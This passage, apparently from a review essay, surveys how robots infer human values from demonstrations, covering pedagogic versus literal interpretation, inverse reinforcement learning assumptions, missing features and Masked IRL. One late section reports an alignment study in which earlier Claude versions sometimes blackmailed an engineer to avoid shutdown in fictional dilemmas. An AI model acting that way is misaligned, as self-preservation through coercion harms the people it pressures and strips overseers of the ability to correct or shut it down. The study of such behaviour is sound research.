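Ho and colleagues then tested whether people behave this way. In the first of two experiments, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid one group for reaching the goal. They paid the other group according to how well a partner who didn't know where the goal was would do after seeing their path. On average, people who were showing took the clearer path on 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task, even though reaching the goal already reveals it. The showing group also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, where the model predicts that the two groups would behave alike.

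The second experiment is closer to value learning, because the partner had to learn which features matter. The 58 participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to a goal, knowing which colours were safe. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which makes eight possible reward functions. Participants who were doing the task took short routes, while those who were showing it visited a greater variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. These detours carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points.

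The researchers gave the recorded paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the person is just doing the task. It recovered the value of the colours better from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. So a robot can benefit from teaching even if it treats demonstrations as ordinary attempts at the task. It may have helped that the researchers did not let the algorithm assign a positive reward to any tile except the goal. Otherwise it might have inferred from a person's loops over safe orange tiles that she likes orange.

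### Acting on the world and on an observer's beliefs

The formula for showing has no term for the task itself, so a teacher who followed it strictly would walk over a penalized tile whenever that informed her partner. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) corrects this by separating instrumental planning, which aims to change the world, from belief-directed planning, which aims to change what an observer thinks. A father who shows his daughter how to tie her shoes wants the shoes tied and wants her to learn how, so he has to predict both what his hands will do to the laces and what she will conclude from watching.

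They tested this with a task about how things work, in which eighty people crossed a grid, losing one point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile. Green tiles could throw a player two squares forward. In each round they were either strong, and did so three times in four, or weak, and did so one time in four. People who had to show a partner whether the tiles were strong or weak jumped more often, and more of their jumps risked landing on red. Such a jump is informative even when it fails, because a person would be unlikely to try it unless she expected the tile to carry her across. But this only works if the observer thinks about her intentions. A simulated teacher designed for an observer who learns only from where the jumps land did not take these extra risks.

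Observers gained much more from watching demonstrations meant to teach than from being told that the demonstrator meant to teach. New participants watched the recorded tile paths and judged which colours were safe. Watching someone who had been trying to teach multiplied their odds of a correct judgement by 1.5. Being told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate multiplied the odds by only 1.14. In the jumping task, teaching demonstrations more than doubled the odds, and telling observers about the demonstrator's intentions made no difference.

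*Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance. The researchers asked 60 people to place identical-looking keys on trays so that a stranger could work out which door each key opened, and asked 50 others to guess the doors. A model that weighs clarity against walking distance correlated at 0.95 with where people put the keys, while a model based on distance alone correlated at 0.32. For the guesses, a model based on distance alone correlated at 0.91, and adding reasoning about the designer's intentions raised this to 0.95. The researchers tuned all the models to these same data, so the correlations show how well the models fit the data, not how well they would predict new choices.

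Both readings assume that observers look for the reward behind a path instead of copying the path. *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations* (Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf, 2024) reports a small study in which 17 people watched demonstrations on one map and then had to find a route on another. A model that infers rewards explained 205 of the 224 routes better than a model that copies actions from similar places.

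Knowing that someone means to teach does matter more in some experiments with infants. Ho and colleagues apply their model to one by Ildikó Király, Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, in which infants watched an adult switch on a light with their head. The adult's hands were either busy holding a blanket or free on the table. When the adult had first looked at the infant and called the infant's name, infants copied the head movement more often if the hands had been free. The researchers detected no difference without this greeting. An adult with free hands could have used them, so the head movement looks like part of the lesson, but when the hands are busy it looks like a way of coping with the blanket.

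### What a teacher leaves out

A learner who trusts a teacher can also learn from what she doesn't show. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, gave 85 preschool children a toy with four hidden functions: it squeaked, lit up, played music and had a mirror inside a tube. For one group, an adult said she would show how her toy worked, then made it squeak. A second group saw the same demonstration, but the adult then interrupted the lesson and left. A third saw her set off the squeak as if by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then played alone with the toy.

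| What the child saw | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 | Share of play time spent on the squeaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete lesson | 4.00 | 0.72 | 68% |
| A lesson that the adult broke off | 5.30 | 1.30 | 53% |
| An accidental squeak | 5.90 | 1.20 | 38% |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 | not measured |

The children seem to have reasoned that a helpful adult who knew of more functions would have demonstrated them. This inference is sound when the adult is helpful, but here it led to a false conclusion because the adult was deliberately hiding three functions.

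In a second experiment with 64 children, some overheard the lesson. Those who heard the adult teach another child explored about as little as those she taught directly, while those who heard her teach a grown-up explored more. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a teacher fits her lesson to what her pupil already knows, so a child can apply the lesson to herself only if the pupil knows about as much as she does. They admit that the children may have paid less attention to a lesson for their own parent. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, a later study that also gave preschoolers a toy with four functions, found that instruction narrowed what children tried only when it came with a demonstration. People usually teach robots with this combination too.

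This view changes what a robot can infer about values from missing evidence. If the laptop alone determines which paths the owner chooses, a robot that reads her choices literally learns nothing about whether she cares about her face. A robot that assumes she is teaching may conclude that she doesn't, since a helpful teacher who cared would have included a path that showed it. This conclusion is right only if she meant her lesson to be complete.

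### Robots that expect to be taught

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, brought the psychologists' model into robotics. They use a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot work towards the same reward but only the person knows what it is. She chooses her action a_H with probability proportional to

exp(β · Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)),

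where s is the state of the world, b is what the robot currently believes about her objective, a_R is the robot's action and θ is her true objective. The value Q depends on b because a robot with the right belief gives better help. The robot in turn uses this formula to interpret what she does. Unlike the teacher in Shafto and colleagues' model, she doesn't set out to teach. She wants the job done, and she teaches when a better-informed robot would help with it.

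Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated kitchen. A person wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A robot that interprets her actions literally doesn't infer that she wants soup. A robot that interprets them pedagogically reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach then to make this clear, and helps her make the soup. In a larger version with four recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic pair made the right dish 97% of the time and the literal pair 46%. With a very erratic person, at β = 1, the figures were 29% and 24%.

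These results come from simulated people who behaved exactly as the robot expected. In the literal runs, the person also ignored what the robot believed, so the 51-point gap measures the combined effect of her teaching and the robot's interpretation. Fisac and colleagues note that the two sides also need a shared convention. If a person can press a red or blue button to ask for a red or blue object, using red for red seems natural, but using red for blue would work equally well if both sides expected it.

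A pedagogic reading can also help a person whom a literal robot could not understand. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which two blocks are already stacked, and the person and then the robot each add one more. One shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the first shape, and the robot gives it a probability of only 20%. She puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the other shape would also do this half the time, so the robot's probability for the first shape rises only to 33%, and it puts its block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top, she would have spoiled the shape herself.

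In general, a literal robot that starts with belief b in her shape can raise that belief to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational it takes her to be. If b is below one third, this limit is below one half, and nothing she does will get the shape built. A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have started on top, because that leaves no doubt. It therefore takes a block at the side as a clear sign of the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough when each goal has its own telltale actions and the person loses nothing by taking them. Many real tasks won't meet these conditions.

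Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, who reused the coloured-tile data, question whether robots should interpret people this way. They worry about robots that are wrong about whether a person is teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pedagogic robot responds more strongly to what people do, whether or not they mean to teach, and that this gives people more control over it.

A stronger response can also work against the teacher, as the mug example shows. When the robot earlier weighed three lessons against three possible paths, a literal reading of the path around the near side of the laptop left 41% of its belief on "stay near the person". A robot that expects a teacher with α = 10 assumes that someone teaching it to avoid the laptop would take the far side 91% of the time, because that path raises a literal robot's belief in the lesson to 40%, while either of the others leaves it at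 30%. If she takes the far side, the pedagogic robot almost rules out "stay near the person", but it still can't distinguish "avoid the laptop" from "move in curves", because the two score the same on every path here.

If she takes the near side, however, the robot infers that she would have taken the far side if she had wanted to teach it about the laptop. Its belief in "stay near the person" rises to 84%, twice the literal figure. But she may have taken the near side only because she couldn't reach the far one.

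### What the learner believes decides what is worth showing

In the few-cues view, a person's ranking of her cues stays the same whoever is watching. If people instead choose demonstrations to inform the learner, the cue a person means to convey depends on what the learner might otherwise believe, and it need not be her most valid or most important one. For example, being the national capital is a perfectly valid cue to a German city's size, but a learner who already knows that capitals are large learns nothing from another example.

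This can lead a robot to misjudge her priorities. For the owner who puts the laptop first, the laptop settles 16 of the 28 pairs of paths, so it usually decides most of the choices in an ordinary sample. Suppose she knows the robot has already learned about the laptop, and she can choose the pairs for its next lesson. She will choose from the other 12, in which both paths treat the laptop alike, because only these can teach the robot something new. A robot that mistook her lesson for an ordinary sample would find no sign that she cares about the laptop.

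A person may use a short list of cues to make decisions and still choose demonstrations for what they teach. To do so, she needs some freedom over what to show and a fair idea of what the robot believes, which teachers can get wrong. When the robot picks two paths and asks which she prefers, she has little opportunity to teach because she can only choose one of them.

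## The view that a learner should assume little about the person

Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that when a robot can't tell whether a person is teaching, taking a teacher's path at face value is a safer mistake than treating an ordinary path as a lesson. They accept that a robot that assumes the person is teaching does better when the person teaches exactly as its model predicts, but point out that real people depart from any such model.

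### Grass and pavement

In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed, and it initially assigns equal probability to the grass being allowed or forbidden. A person who is simply walking takes the grass half the time if it is allowed, and always takes the pavement if it is not. A person who wants to teach the robot walks on the grass whenever it is allowed, because only this shows the robot that it is.

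Suppose she takes the pavement. A literal robot assumes she would do this with probability 1 if grass is forbidden and 0.5 if it is allowed, so its belief that grass is forbidden rises to 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3. A pedagogic robot assumes she is teaching and would have used the grass if it were allowed, so it becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If grass is allowed and she is only walking, she will take the pavement half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then be wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

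To compare the four combinations of person and robot, we can take the squared gap between the robot's belief that grass is forbidden and the truth, averaged over the two possible truths. Lower is better:

| | Person who teaches | Person who only walks |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 0 | 0.25 |
| Literal robot | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the same ranking holds in any common-payoff game, which is one where the person and the robot win or lose together. Write U(person, robot) for their shared payoff. The proof has three lines:

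1. U(teacher, pedagogic) ≥ U(teacher, literal), because the pedagogic robot responds to a teacher in the best possible way.
2. U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(walker, literal), because a teacher departs from ordinary walking only in ways that leave the literal robot at least as well off.
3. U(walker, literal) ≥ U(walker, pedagogic), because the literal robot responds in the best possible way to someone who is only walking.

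Lines 2 and 3 show that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a walker. This holds even if the teacher is imperfect, as long as she does no worse than if she had just walked.

This supports literal robots less than it seems to, because it compares outcomes with two different people, and a designer can choose only the robot. She needs to know how much the wrong robot loses with a given person. In the grass example, the literal robot loses 0.06 with a teacher and the pedagogic robot loses 0.08 with a walker, so the literal robot is slightly safer.

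The block-stacking example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can also favor the pedagogic robot. Suppose 30% of people want the shape that needs both new blocks at the side. A literal robot never builds that shape, so it succeeds with 70% of people whether or not they teach. A pedagogic robot succeeds with every teacher and with 65% of those who aren't teaching. The proof still holds, but a designer who picks the pedagogic robot risks losing five percentage points for a possible gain of 30. The choice should depend on how many people teach and how closely they fit the robot's model of a teacher.

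### People who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested this on Ho and colleagues' recordings of people crossing coloured tiles, some only to score points and others also to teach a partner. A literal robot and a pedagogic robot each inferred from each recording which of eight possible reward functions was the real one. In the pedagogic robot's model, a teacher earns the task's points plus a bonus whenever the probability that a literal robot assigns to the right answer rises. Earlier work had tuned both robots' models to these recordings.

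As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only scoring points than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were teaching, where the pedagogic robot was expected to do better. That difference was not statistically significant, so the result shows only that assuming people were teaching brought no detectable gain even when they were.

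The pedagogic robot outperformed the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed its model, so it did worse with real teachers because they differ from that model. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people who were only scoring points better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest just did the task, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have outperformed the literal one. People must also differ from the teaching model in ways that the researchers didn't identify.

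Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a better model of people, in which a person switches from step to step between teaching and just doing the task. This model predicted people's steps far better, but the robot's estimates of the reward were no more accurate.

They use a small example to show how a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring goals. In a version about walks, each person has goal A or goal B and walks left, down the middle or right. Of nine recorded walks, three are by people with goal A (two left, one middle) and six are by people with goal B (two middle, four right). An accurate model matches these frequencies. A distorted model assumes that people with goal B take the middle two times in three, when they do so one time in three. The nine walks are four times as probable under the accurate model as under the distorted one.

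Suppose a robot uses each model to infer goals, starting with equal probabilities for A and B. After a middle walk, the probability of B stays at 1/2 under the accurate model and rises to 2/3 under the distorted one. B is the true goal in two of the three middle walks. Over all nine walks, the combined probability of the true goals is 0.125 under the accurate model and 0.148 under the distorted one.

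The distorted model does better here only because the robot's starting beliefs are wrong. Goal B was twice as common as goal A, and the model's error happens to offset the error in those beliefs. With correct starting beliefs, the accurate model would do better. But every real model of people is only roughly right, and such a model can predict well by capturing habits unrelated to anyone's goals.

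One tile game is also a narrow test. A person who teaches by walking over orange tiles shows even a robot that interprets her literally that orange is safe. Language helps a literal listener less, because speakers leave out what they expect listeners to fill in. In the simulations in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), learners who didn't account for these omissions struggled to learn from speakers who relied on them.

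Current language models tend to make the opposite mistake and assume too much about the person. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) reports an experiment in which models followed incomplete instructions from a speaker who did not mean them to fill the gaps from context. Even when feedback suggested that filling the gaps this way was probably wrong, Claude did it in 92.4% of cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%.

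### Behaviour alone does not settle what a person values

A literal robot still assumes that people's choices are noisily rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner needs some assumption of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the rule that turns what she wants into what she does. Her behaviour is then p(R).

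Imagine a robot that already knows what she would do in every situation, so it has nothing more to learn from watching her. It still can't work out R. Whatever reward function we pick, some planner combines with it to produce her behaviour, if only the planner that ignores the reward and always does what she does. When the owner of the robot arm steers around her laptop, the robot could conclude any of the following:

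- She wants nothing, and moves this way regardless.
- She wants exactly the movements she makes, and is perfect at choosing them.
- She wants to avoid exactly those movements, and always picks what she wants least.

If she wants to keep the laptop dry and plans fairly well, her behaviour is also just as consistent with wanting it soaked and choosing actions that work against that goal.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't help here. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The three odd explanations add very little to that program, so they are among the simplest.

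The mirror image is about as long as the true account, since it only flips two signs. The true account is probably longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify each of her biases and its strength. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last step and support it with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include such details.

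The robot can't play safe either, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Only an assumption that goes beyond the observations can break the tie. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. One example is noisily rational choice, which rules out the mirror image by assuming that people more often pick what they value more. People must share some normative assumptions, since they often agree when they judge each other's motives. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between wants and behaviour from tasks where researchers already know the reward. This works if people pursue their own goals the same way they pursue the goals in those tasks.

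Knowing which cues a person used can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she would lose. These aims are opposites, but each explains her call. If we knew whether she went by the cards or by Bob's manner, we could tell which aim she had, as long as she acts sensibly on her own estimate.

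This makes psychologists' evidence about which cues people use more valuable to a learner than it first appears. The learner can use it to predict what a person will choose, and sometimes also to work out what she was trying to achieve.

### How much noise to assume

A learner that assumes noisily rational choice has to pick a value for β, which sets how closely choices follow the reward. Researchers often leave it at 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) finds that setting β too high is worse than setting it too low.

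For example, suppose a person whose true β is 1 chooses three times between the same two paths, one worth 2 to her and the other 1. She picks the worse path 27% of the time, so there is an 18% chance that she picks it at least twice. The robot only has to work out which path is worth more. If she picks the worse path twice, a robot that assumes β = 1 ends up 73% sure of the wrong answer, while one that assumes β = 5 ends up 99.3% sure. A robot that sets β too low learns slowly but is less likely to become certain of a mistake.

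Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring β. They gave simulated people known goals, fitted β to the resulting choices, and then used that value to learn unknown goals, which worked about as well as using the true β. Fitting β also helped when the simulated people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment of a path, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. In a study of seven people, it improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes.

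The right kind of data to collect also depends on β. In these simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people chose well, but less informative when people were very error-prone. Someone who chooses almost at random among all possible paths will often demonstrate one that reveals little, whereas the robot can choose two useful paths for the person to compare.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a learner with complete knowledge of a noisily rational person's behaviour will rank every course of action correctly even if it has β wrong. This is because behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also explains. If the person's β is 1 and the robot assumes 5, the robot will infer the right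 preferences, but each will seem a fifth as strong as it is. The overconfident robot above went wrong because it had only three comparisons.

Skalse and Abate also show that a robot can assume less about a person if it only needs to find the best course of action. It is enough for the person to take the best action more often than any other in every situation, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. The owner who goes down an ordered list of features meets this condition, and the robot that had seen all 28 pairs of her paths ranked them correctly even though its model of her choices was wrong.

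The robot must also assume how much the person discounts later rewards and what she expects her actions to do, and errors in these assumptions are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that if either assumption is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be far from the true one. For example, if she believes that the arm wobbles more than it does, she may keep it very far from the laptop. A robot that assumes she knows how steady the arm is will then overestimate how much she cares about the laptop. Skalse and Abate's results cover the worst case, so they don't show how often such large errors occur.

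*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a robot whose model is wrong still gets a definite reward function, which may not be the person's. The output may give no sign that the model is wrong.

Even the right model of a person leaves her reward partly undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour fixes a noisily rational person's reward only up to a "potential", which is like a bonus that she gains on entering a state and loses on leaving it. Such bonuses don't affect what she does, so they are harmless in the setting where the robot learned, but they can affect the robot's behaviour if it later discounts future rewards at a different rate.

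A robot can make weaker assumptions about a person if it needs to learn less about her preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the robot assumes only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn what she likes best by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. But with this assumption alone, no method can guarantee that the robot learns how much she values the alternatives. Learning those values requires a stronger assumption, such as that her choices become noisily rational as she learns.

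### When the intended feature is missing

A learner can only choose among the explanations it is able to consider, which make up its hypothesis space. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup too close to a person, who pushes the arm away. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it has one for distance from the table. Her push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to carry cups low.

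The mistake follows from the standard rule for learning from a push:

new weights = old weights − s · (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(original path)).

Here Φ sums each feature along a path, the weights are penalties, and s is the step size. The rule changes the weight of every known feature that the push affected, whether or not the person meant to affect it.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the push makes sense as an attempt to change the features the robot knows about. If she had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down, so a sideways push suggests that she wanted something else. The robot estimates β from each push:

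β̂ = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)),

where u is her push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features in the same way, and k is the number of joints she can move, seven in their experiments. Suppose her push has a squared effort of 10. If the smallest sufficient push has 9, β̂ is 3.5, and she probably meant to change those features. If the smallest has 1, β̂ is 0.39, and the robot should learn little from her push.

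The researchers first asked 12 people to correct a robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had a feature for what the person was correcting. In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot while it was learning. When the intended feature was missing, the cautious robot's paths ended up significantly closer to what people wanted than those of a robot that learned from every push, but the two did equally well when the feature was present. People also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot.

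The remedy keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot still hasn't learned to keep away from people. The remedy also assumes that people push efficiently. If someone exaggerates a push to make her point, she could look as if she meant something else, and the robot would then not learn from the push.

Later methods try to add the missing feature. Andreea Bobu and others introduced one in 2021, called feature expansive reward learning. A person moves the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from above the laptop to farther away from it. A neural network learns the feature from these movements.

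Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found that such traces fail when objects stand close together. With a cup next to the laptop, none of their models learned that only the laptop mattered. The researchers then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop, and one of their four models learned a feature close to the right one. They produced all the traces themselves, so the study doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

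Sometimes the robot has the right feature but the person has barely demonstrated it, perhaps because it was hard to show. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a robot that detects such features, says in ordinary language which ones it is unsure about, and asks for demonstrations that cover them. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, it recovered people's rewards significantly better than robots that made random requests or only watched. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes using the same detection when people compare paths, to direct their attention to the uncertain features.

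## The view that people should say which features matter

Merker and colleagues' robot chooses its questions by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady if they care about it and can control it, so if a feature varies widely, they may not have shown it properly. This wouldn't help in the mug scene, because until someone moves the laptop, neither the distance to it nor the distance to the person varies much, and nothing prompts the robot to ask about either.

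Hwang and colleagues argue that a demonstration shows how to do a task but not what matters for it, so the person teaching the robot should also tell it to stay away from the laptop. This could save a lot of data. If each comparison provides one bit, a learner may need eight comparisons to single out one of the 242 possible preferences in the mug scene. If it already knows that only the distance to the laptop matters, a single comparison can determine whether the person prefers more distance or less.

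*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes the same division of work. People correct the robot's set of features in words over several rounds, and use demonstrations to show their preferences among those features.

Comparisons can come with reasons too. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), each choice between two robot paths carries a short explanation such as "avoids collisions". The method represents the explanation as a direction in the space where the model encodes its inputs, then trains the model to score paths by what lies along that direction and give less weight to everything else. When features that had occurred together in training no longer did, the model was up to 1.5 times as accurate at judging paths as rival methods. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends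 that people who compare answers from language models give short reasons, starting with the cases where the model is least certain which features an answer has.

### How Masked IRL uses an instruction

Hwang and colleagues' method, Masked IRL, learns one reward function for many preferences. The function takes an instruction as input, so the same path can score well under one instruction and badly under another. Earlier methods also used instructions this way, but nothing stopped them from relying on parts of the scene irrelevant to the instruction.

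Of the 19 numbers that describe the scene, three give the position of the robot's hand, nine give its rotation, three each give the positions of the person and the laptop, and one gives the height of the table. The language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then creates the mask by marking each number as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). For "Stay away from the laptop", it should mark only the six numbers for the positions of the hand and the laptop as relevant.

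Training then looks for the reward function r that minimises

L_IRL + λ · Σ (1 − m_j) · |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|.

L_IRL measures how poorly the reward explains the demonstrations, assuming noisily rational choice. In the second term, m_j is the mark for number j, and the sum runs over all 19 numbers and all states s in the demonstrations. The training program adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to one number at a time. If that number is irrelevant, any resulting change in the reward adds a penalty, weighted by λ.

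Suppose the mug is 50 centimetres from the laptop and 30 from the person, and two candidate rewards explain her path equally well. One rises with the distance to the laptop, and the other falls with the distance to the person. The program then moves the person 40 centimetres further from the mug. The first reward stays the same, but the second changes by 0.4 (in metres) and incurs a penalty of that size, which distinguishes it from the first.

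Even a perfect mask can't rule out every wrong reward. The position of the hand is relevant to nearly every instruction, so a reward for keeping to the left half of the table would incur no penalty. If the laptop were always on the right, this reward would also fit every demonstration. The robot still needs to see the laptop in different places. Hwang and colleagues used 20 arrangements of the objects.

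They also tried the simpler approach of deleting the irrelevant numbers, but then demonstrations can't correct GPT-4o's mistakes. If GPT-4o marks the laptop's position as irrelevant and the program deletes it, the robot can never learn to avoid the laptop, however often the person steers around it. With a penalty, enough demonstrations can outweigh the mistake. In simulation, both approaches beat the earlier method when the masks were perfect. With GPT-4o's masks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty still helped.

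The simulated people had preferences drawn from the 242, and the researchers counted how often each learned reward scored the better of two new paths higher. Overall, Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier methods that use language, with up to 4.7 times less data. Two experts then guided a real arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. When the researchers used each learned reward to choose from a set of paths, Masked IRL's choices fell short of the best path by 45% less than the earlier method's did. With perfect masks, they fell short by 59% less.

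These results are good, but they show only how much a robot gains from a true statement of what matters, not how often people would give it one. The experts were acting out preferences that the researchers had assigned, and the instructions in the simulations came from the simulated people's true preferences.

### Vague instructions and unmentioned features

People often give incomplete instructions. If the person says only "Stay away", Masked IRL gives another language model, GPT-5, her instruction, her demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 then writes a fuller instruction that would explain why her path differs from the shortest one. In the mug scene, her path bends away from the laptop and towards her, so she can't have meant for the robot to stay away from her. When several objects fit, GPT-5 writes several instructions and the robot trains on all of them,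 including any wrong ones.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with six preferences: staying close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. They left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. A random guess would be right a third of the time when the object is missing and half the time when the relation is, so the demonstrations clearly helped. The masks improved too, though mainly in one respect:

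| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that GPT-4o marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

With clarified instructions, GPT-4o marked fewer irrelevant numbers but still missed about as many relevant ones. Missing a relevant number is the worse mistake, because training then pushes the robot to ignore something the person cares about. The test was also easy, with three objects and one relevant feature at a time, while a real kitchen has many more things to stay away from.

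A harder problem is that a mask treats whatever the person doesn't mention as irrelevant. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" hasn't said that the tilt of the mug is unimportant, and if she wants to keep the laptop dry, she probably cares about it. A mask based on her sentence still marks the nine rotation numbers as irrelevant, so the robot is penalized for taking tilt into account. If she holds the mug level in her demonstrations, they provide evidence that tilt matters, which is another reason not to delete any features. GPT-4o could also guess that tilt matters around laptops, but then the robot is relying on a language model's estimate of what people usually care about, and she may be unusual.

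### Training a language model on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* suggests that reasons can matter a great deal in training language models too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude, Anthropic's language model, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, earlier versions sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to think carefully and be open about uncertainty, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant again resisted in every transcript, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to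 about 3%.

This part of the work bears most directly on stating relevance, because the assistant avoids the misdeed in both sets of transcripts and the main difference is how much it says about why. But the best set of extra instructions also told the assistant to follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, so the responses may have shown better conduct as well as better reasons. Claude also wrote the reasons, so no person had to say what mattered to them. And we can't tell from the misbehaviour rate alone whether a model that learns to give good reasons also decides by them.

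The experiment with ethical advice is less direct evidence. In its training data, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant advises her. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) of this advice reduced the rate to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas with reasons. The advice also led to less misbehaviour on a broader automated audit. Both datasets contained reasons, so having reasons can't explain why advice did better. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why, and without this step the rate was 19%. Good answers evidently mattered more than the change of setting, but the rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

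Kutasov and colleagues also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The documents state in general terms what matters. The stories describe their characters' reasons, but they may work mainly by changing the model's predictions of what an AI character will do. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know whether the stories need to describe the characters' inner lives, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would work. They also found that adding unused tools to the training conversations helped, but this finding is about the variety of the training data, not whether people should state what matters.

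### When people teach each other by telling or showing

Experiments with human learners allow a more direct comparison of words and demonstrations. In one by Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, a learner had eight seconds to steer a robot character around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles were worth something, triangles nothing, and squares cost points, while the colour determined how many. The learner saw only shapes and colours. A teacher, who saw the values, could help after each of ten rounds, either by sending messages or by playing the round again while the learner watched. Half of the teachers could also see the shapes and colours. The 164 pairs, and 111 people who played alone, got these average scores:

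| Who played | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alone, seeing the values | 168 |
| With a teacher who demonstrated and saw only the values | 105 |
| With a teacher who wrote and saw shapes and colours | 100 |
| With a teacher who demonstrated and saw shapes and colours | 98 |
| With a teacher who wrote and saw only the values | 59 |
| Alone, seeing only shapes and colours | 59 |

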